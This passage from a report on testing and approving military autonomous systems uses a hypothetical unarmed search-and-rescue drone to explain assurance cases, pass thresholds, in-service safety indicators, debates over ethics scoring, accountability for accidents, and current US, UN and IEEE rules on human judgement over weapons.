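The department has made more progress on rules and advice. Its manuals set out what testers must do and its guidebooks explain how, according to a briefing by CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre. *DoD Manual 5000.101* came out in December 2024. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) followed in February 2025, seven months before the guidebook on autonomous systems. Jamison (2026) reports in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* that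 the department, by then calling itself the Department of War, issued a manual on cyber testing in March 2026.

Much of this advice answers the question Brutzman and Blais asked in 2021. Under the old approach, testers worked in separate stages and largely assumed that a system would stay the same once in service. The guidebook on autonomous systems calls for testing from the first prototype until retirement. But the department acknowledges that its policies do not always support continuous testing, and that pressure for quick results conflicts with the need for reliable ones.

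The 2024 manual also did not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, because the department considered the test procedures for them immature. A navy whose drone used a language model to interpret camera images would have had to work out for itself how to test that part.

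## From measurements to a decision to deploy

After a navy tests a drone, a commander has to decide from the results whether to deploy it. She may have a count of border crossings, a record of how many planted errors her supervisors caught and a failure rate from a simulator, but no formula turns these into a decision. Engineers who run railways, nuclear plants and aircraft face the same difficulty. Many of them write an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to its evidence and assumptions.

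### How an assurance case works

The claim has to be specific enough that a test could show it to be false. "The drone is safe" is too vague for that, but testers could check the claim that "on daytime searches of up to six hours, this version of the drone will stay out of forbidden airspace."

Suppose a small unarmed drone searches the sea for survivors at 20 metres per second. Its software begins a turn when the satellite receiver shows that the drone is 500 metres from a forbidden area. In trials, the receiver's error never exceeded 50 metres. The software reacts within two seconds, during which the drone flies up to 40 metres, and the turn takes up to 110 metres more. At worst, these distances total 200 metres, and the drone stays 300 metres from the forbidden area.

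The three measurements are the evidence, and the sum is the argument that connects them to the claim. The assumptions are everything else that has to be true: the chart shows the border in the right place, the wind is no stronger than in the trials, and nobody is jamming the satellite signal. If jamming pushes the receiver's error above 350 metres, the drone can cross the border even though every measurement in the trials was correct, and the commander could not have learned this from a count of 300 clean flights.

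Reviewers look for defeaters, which are findings that would undermine the case. The most obvious is that the drone crossed the border. A defeater can also discredit the evidence without showing that the claim is false. If testers tracked the drone with the same receiver that it steers by, a faulty receiver would hide a crossing from both the testers and the drone. Sound evidence may also fail to support the claim. Testers who measured the turn with an empty drone have not shown how far it will travel while turning with a life raft underneath.

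The people who write a case usually want it approved, so they are poor at finding its defeaters. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that those who prepared the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed it was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for 30 years. A navy can reduce this risk by having someone outside the project list the defeaters before the trials begin, when nobody yet knows which ones the results will support.

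### Four claims for a search drone

Before sending the search drone out, the commander needs more than the claim about the border. An invented case might contain these four:

| Claim | Metric | Tested conditions | Finding that withdraws approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| It finds people | Share of floating dummies found | 200 daytime searches, waves up to 2 m | Fewer than 16 of 20 dummies found in a monthly check |
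| It keeps out of forbidden areas | Crossings per approach to a border | 300 approaches, no jamming | Any crossing, or a positioning error above 100 m |
| Its supervisor can stop it in time | Share of planted hazards avoided within 30 s | 100 hazards during four-hour watches, radio working | Any late stop near another aircraft |
| Its logs show who decided what | Share of decisions that an outsider traces correctly | 500 decisions, including handovers between ships | One decision in an incident that nobody can trace |

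The last column is the most useful, because the navy fills it in before anyone has a reason to explain away a bad result. Its thresholds need some thought. Suppose the drone found 94% of the dummies in its trials. If it still performs that well, it will find fewer than 16 of 20 in only about 0.6% of monthly checks. If its true rate has dropped to 70%, it will fall short in about three checks out of four. A stricter threshold of 19 would ground a good drone about one month in three, and crews would soon learn to ignore it.

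Now suppose the results are 94% for finding people, 100% for staying out of forbidden areas and 99% for tracing decisions, but supervisors stop the drone in time in only 62 of 100 cases when the planted hazard, a rescue helicopter, flies into the search area. The average of the four results is about 89%, which seems like a passing score. Improving the search result to 100% would raise the average to 90% without making the helicopter crew any safer.

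A drone that finds more survivors would probably create more danger, because a helicopter comes each time the drone finds someone. Over 100 searches, a drone that finds survivors 80% of the time brings in 80 helicopters, and one with a 94% success rate brings in 94. If one helicopter visit in ten requires an emergency stop and 38% of stops are late, the first drone would make about 3.0 late stops and the second about 3.6.

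The commander should therefore require every claim to hold, even though this means rejecting more good drones. If each of four independent tests wrongly fails a good drone one time in ten, a good drone passes all four only 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the time. The navy can reduce these wrongful failures with larger tests. Averaging the results would also let more good drones through, but only by letting through drones like this one as well.

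If a claim fails, the commander could still approve the drone for searches without helicopters, or require it to land before anyone calls one. Either restriction removes the need for an emergency stop, but depends on helicopter crews always announcing themselves. Someone then has to check whether they do, particularly when the helicopter belongs to a coastguard that doesn't know about the drone.

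### Testing the assumptions after release

An approval can become wrong even if the drone doesn't change, because jammers appear, crews change and people find new uses for it. A safety performance indicator is a measurement, taken in service, that tests a particular claim or assumption in the case. The term comes from UL 4600, a safety standard for driverless vehicles first published in 2020. Square kilometres searched per hour would be an ordinary performance figure, because no safety claim in the table depends on it.

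The receiver's error is a good indicator. If somebody jams satellite signals nearby and the error grows from 50 to 200 metres, the drone will use 350 of its 500 metres. The count of border crossings will stay at zero, even though half of the original safety margin is gone. A limit of 100 metres on the error would alert the navy well before the drone crossed.

Backups can hide a fault for a long time. Suppose the drone carries two receivers, and the case assumes that each fails independently on one mission in 1,000, so that both fail together once in a million missions. If one of them fails on one mission in ten instead, both will fail together once in 10,000 missions, a hundred times as often as the case assumes. The crew may not notice, because the other receiver takes over each time. A navy that logs every receiver failure, including the harmless ones, would see the problem within a few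 dozen missions.

Somebody has to count how often a drone resorts to an emergency procedure as well as how often the procedure works, because a change in either number alters the risk. If the drone loses radio contact on 5% of missions and then gets home 99% of the time, the navy loses one drone in 2,000 missions. If it gets home only 90% of the time, the navy loses one in 200.

Missed survivors are harder to count, since nobody logs a person the drone did not see. But a drone with two kinds of camera makes an estimate possible. Suppose that over a season the thermal camera detects 40 people and the ordinary camera 30, and that 24 people appear on both. The thermal camera found 24 of the 30 people seen by the ordinary one, or 80%. If it finds 80% of everyone, there were 40 ÷ 0.8, or 50, people in the water. The two cameras together found 46, so the drone missed about four. This estimate assumes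 that a person missed by one camera is no more likely to be missed by the other. Waves can hide a swimmer from both, so the navy should treat four as a minimum.

Crews should also record surprises, meaning events that nobody considered when writing the case. If there are five in the first 50 missions, about one of the next ten missions will probably bring another, which is a high rate for a drone that works out of radio range. The rate should fall as engineers deal with each surprise. If it rises, the drone may have got worse or the sea it works in may have changed, and either is a reason to reopen the case.

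An indicator achieves little unless a named officer has the power to ground the drone when the indicator passes its limit. Sometimes an outside regulator does this, as California's did when it barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Indicators are also subject to Goodhart's law. If crews are punished for reporting near misses, they will report fewer.

### The dispute over scoring ethics

None of the four claims in the table gives the drone a mark for ethics. Whether an assurance case should include one is disputed.

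DARPA wants ethical benchmarks for autonomous weapons, and hopes that its ASIMOV programme will give military testers a common language for them. Such benchmarks would help buyers, who cannot check a manufacturer's bare claim that its drone is ethical. If the drone has to reach a stated score in a test that somebody else runs, the buyer can catch a false claim, compare two products and notice when an update lowers the drone's performance. DARPA also intends to release its tools to the public, so that outsiders could repeat the tests.

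A check's independence depends on who designs and runs it, not on whether it produces a number. Air accident investigators are independent, yet they report their findings mostly in prose. A manufacturer that writes its own difficulty table can give itself an excellent score, and the formulas in REBAR would allow this. Numbers are most valuable for comparisons over time. Without them, even honest reviewers would struggle to show that version 5 of a drone behaves slightly worse than version 4.

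Brutzman and Blais would leave ethical judgement to people and use metrics only to show whether the machine followed its orders. This division gives testers something they can measure and keeps it clear who made the ethical choice.

The division is less clean in practice because many ethical choices enter an order as plain numbers. If the drone has to turn for home with 20% of its fuel left instead of 10%, it is safer but has less time above the survivors. If the manufacturer set 20% as the default and nobody changed it, the drone will score perfectly for obeying a decision that no commander consciously made. Brutzman and Blais could reply that this is why they want the commander to read and approve the whole order. That is a good reply as long as the order shows her the defaults and their drawbacks.

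Critics of ethical scores object that a single number looks more authoritative than it is and hides value choices in its weights. For example, a score might award one point for each percentage point of survivors found and deduct five for each border crossing per 100 missions. A manufacturer could then gain a point by letting its drone cross the border once more in every 100 missions, if doing so found another 6% of survivors. The score would rise by the same amount whether the neighbouring country was friendly or the crossing might start a fight, though many people would accept the trade in the first case and refuse it in the second.

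Defenders of scoring can answer that people without a formula also weigh rescuing survivors against respecting borders, but they do it inconsistently and without telling anyone how. Opponents can at least challenge published weights. That is true, but this is a better reason for publishing the weights than for combining the results into one score. A commander who sees the two results separately can apply weights that suit the situation.

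Industry experience suggests that choosing a metric may not be the hardest part. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) is a 12-month case study of the drug company AstraZeneca as it prepared for and underwent an independent audit of its use of AI. The company had published five ethical principles in November 2020, including fairness and accountability, and let each part of the business develop its own way of applying them.

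Earlier research on such audits had mostly proposed metrics and ways to display them. Mökander and Floridi found that the main difficulties were familiar problems of running a large organisation: getting decentralised units to use the same standards, deciding what the audit covered, communicating with staff and managing change, and measuring actual outcomes. They also warned that broad agreement on principles can hide deep political disagreement about what words like "fairness" mean.

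The finding comes from a single drug company, whose software rarely has to make a decision within 20 seconds. But if it carries over to unmanned systems, most of a metric's benefit may come before anyone calculates it, when people argue about what it should cover. An officer, an engineer and a lawyer who have to agree on what counts as a "late stop" will probably discover that they had different things in mind. On this view, people should meet to discuss a system whether its ethical score is poor or good. The evidence so far favours basing approval on separate counts of particular failures and using any combined score only to start that discussion.

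### Who answers for a bad outcome

Suppose the commander approves the search drone despite the 62% result, and it hits a rescue helicopter because the supervisor reacts too late. According to the log, she had 30 seconds and did not press the button, so she would be easy to blame. Blaming her would be an example of what Elish called a moral crumple zone, because the navy's own tests had shown that trained supervisors fail to stop the drone soon enough more than a third of the time.

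An assurance case makes it easier to assign responsibility fairly if a named person signs each part. The manufacturer answers for test results that it falsified or left out. The officer who accepted the case answers for approving the drone despite a failed claim. A commander answers for sending the drone out in four-metre waves when it was tested only in waves of up to two metres. The supervisor answers for what she could have prevented, which may be very little. Several people can be responsible for the same accident, and courts may divide legal liability differently.

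The drone can't be held accountable for what it does. *Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment* (Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum, 2021) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For the search drone, the forum might be a board of inquiry or a parliament. Somebody has to decide which before an accident happens, because what the logs need to contain depends on the forum.

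Verdiesen and colleagues examined how people oversee autonomous weapons before, during and after use, at the levels of engineering, the people around the machine, and institutions. They found two gaps, both during use. Operators no longer have continuous control once the system is under way, and the literature they reviewed described no process by which institutions could oversee it. They propose to compensate with checks before launch and after landing, assuming that nobody can reach the drone in between.

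The method, adapted from an earlier framework called the Glass Box, begins by translating a value into observable requirements. For the search drone, "lawfulness" might become "respect the neighbour's airspace". The operators could check before launch that the planned route stays 500 metres from the border, and after landing that the drone kept that distance. The people involved draw up the requirements together, ideally with legal advice, and revise them whenever the context changes. If the drone keeps failing a requirement, they have to change either the drone or the requirement.

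Some of the requirements apply to the operators, who may have to obtain authorisation, check the weather or review the recordings afterwards. The drone's software stays a black box, because manufacturers often keep it secret and the people who do the checking may lack the training to understand it. Verdiesen and colleagues illustrate the approach for military surveillance drones with Coloured Petri Nets, a formal way of modelling a process as steps that can happen only when their conditions are met. The work is conceptual, and they do not present it as a field trial.

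It suits long missions without radio better than most proposals, and a navy could start using it with the drones it already has. But the check after landing works only if the drone comes back. If 95 of 100 drones return and all of them kept to their routes, compliance looks like 100%, but it was 95% if the other five were lost because they strayed. The navy should report those five as unresolved, and have the drone send a short record of its decisions by satellite whenever it can.

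### What current rules ask for

Governments mostly agree that a human must be accountable for a weapon, but they rarely specify what evidence is enough to justify deploying it. The main American rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It also calls for realistic testing and for verification of hardware and software. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes "appropriate" as a flexible term, so the directive does not set a pass mark.

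The Department of Defense directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not cover the search drone. If the navy later added a missile to the drone, the directive would apply, and the evidence that the drone finds people would not show that anyone exercised judgement over firing the missile.

According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the department met that deadline, so anyone preparing a case should check for a version newer than the January 2023 text.

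Much of the argument about the revision concerns definitions. The directive's definition covers a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. CSIS wants the definition to include the software that assigns targets to drones as well as the drones that strike them. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours a more modest update. The outcome matters because an assurance case that covers only the drone would omit the shipboard program that directs it.

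A defence official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". The official added that a human has always been in the loop under the directive. That is hard to reconcile with the directive's own text, which defines weapons that can attack without further human intervention and sets out how to develop them.

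Congress may ask for more evidence. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill on 10 June that stresses human judgement and ultimate human responsibility while largely endorsing autonomous weapons. NOTUS reports that the bill would require the Pentagon to tell Congress about incidents with autonomous weapons and share details of its safety tests. This would give Bovens's forum information to question, although the bill does not specify what human judgement involves.

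International talks have produced common language but no treaty. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts meeting under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a report by consensus. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented it the following week, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report calls for human judgement and control, accountability, and measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. It also requires that people be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances, which is close to what an assurance case has to show.

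Austria complained that a few delegations had made last-minute changes and that important paragraphs were missing. Russia said that states should decide for themselves how to exercise control. Before the group's March session, Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament organisation, had reported complaints that the draft no longer contained agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability, which are among the qualities that testers can measure most directly.

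The convention's review conference in November did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028. The Singapore broadcaster CNA, in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States. It also notes that the agreement leaves open whether future measures will be binding.

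Countries use different words for the same requirement. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists "appropriate human oversight" in Britain, "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in NATO and "meaningful human control" in a statement by 42 states. A navy could comply with any of these without measuring how often its supervisors stop a drone in time.

IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is more precise but covers only transparency. It defines separate scales from 0 to 5 for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and expert advisers in legal proceedings, with levels that an assessor can test. At level 3 for users, for example, a supervisor can ask the system why it just did something, and at level 4 she can also ask what it would do in a given situation.

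Unlike the directive, the standard can apply to an unarmed search drone, and the navy could use it to specify the fourth claim in the table. Because each group has its own level, a clear display for the supervisor cannot make up for logs that an investigator cannot read. But a drone could explain its decisions well enough to reach level 5 for every group and still abandon the survivors.
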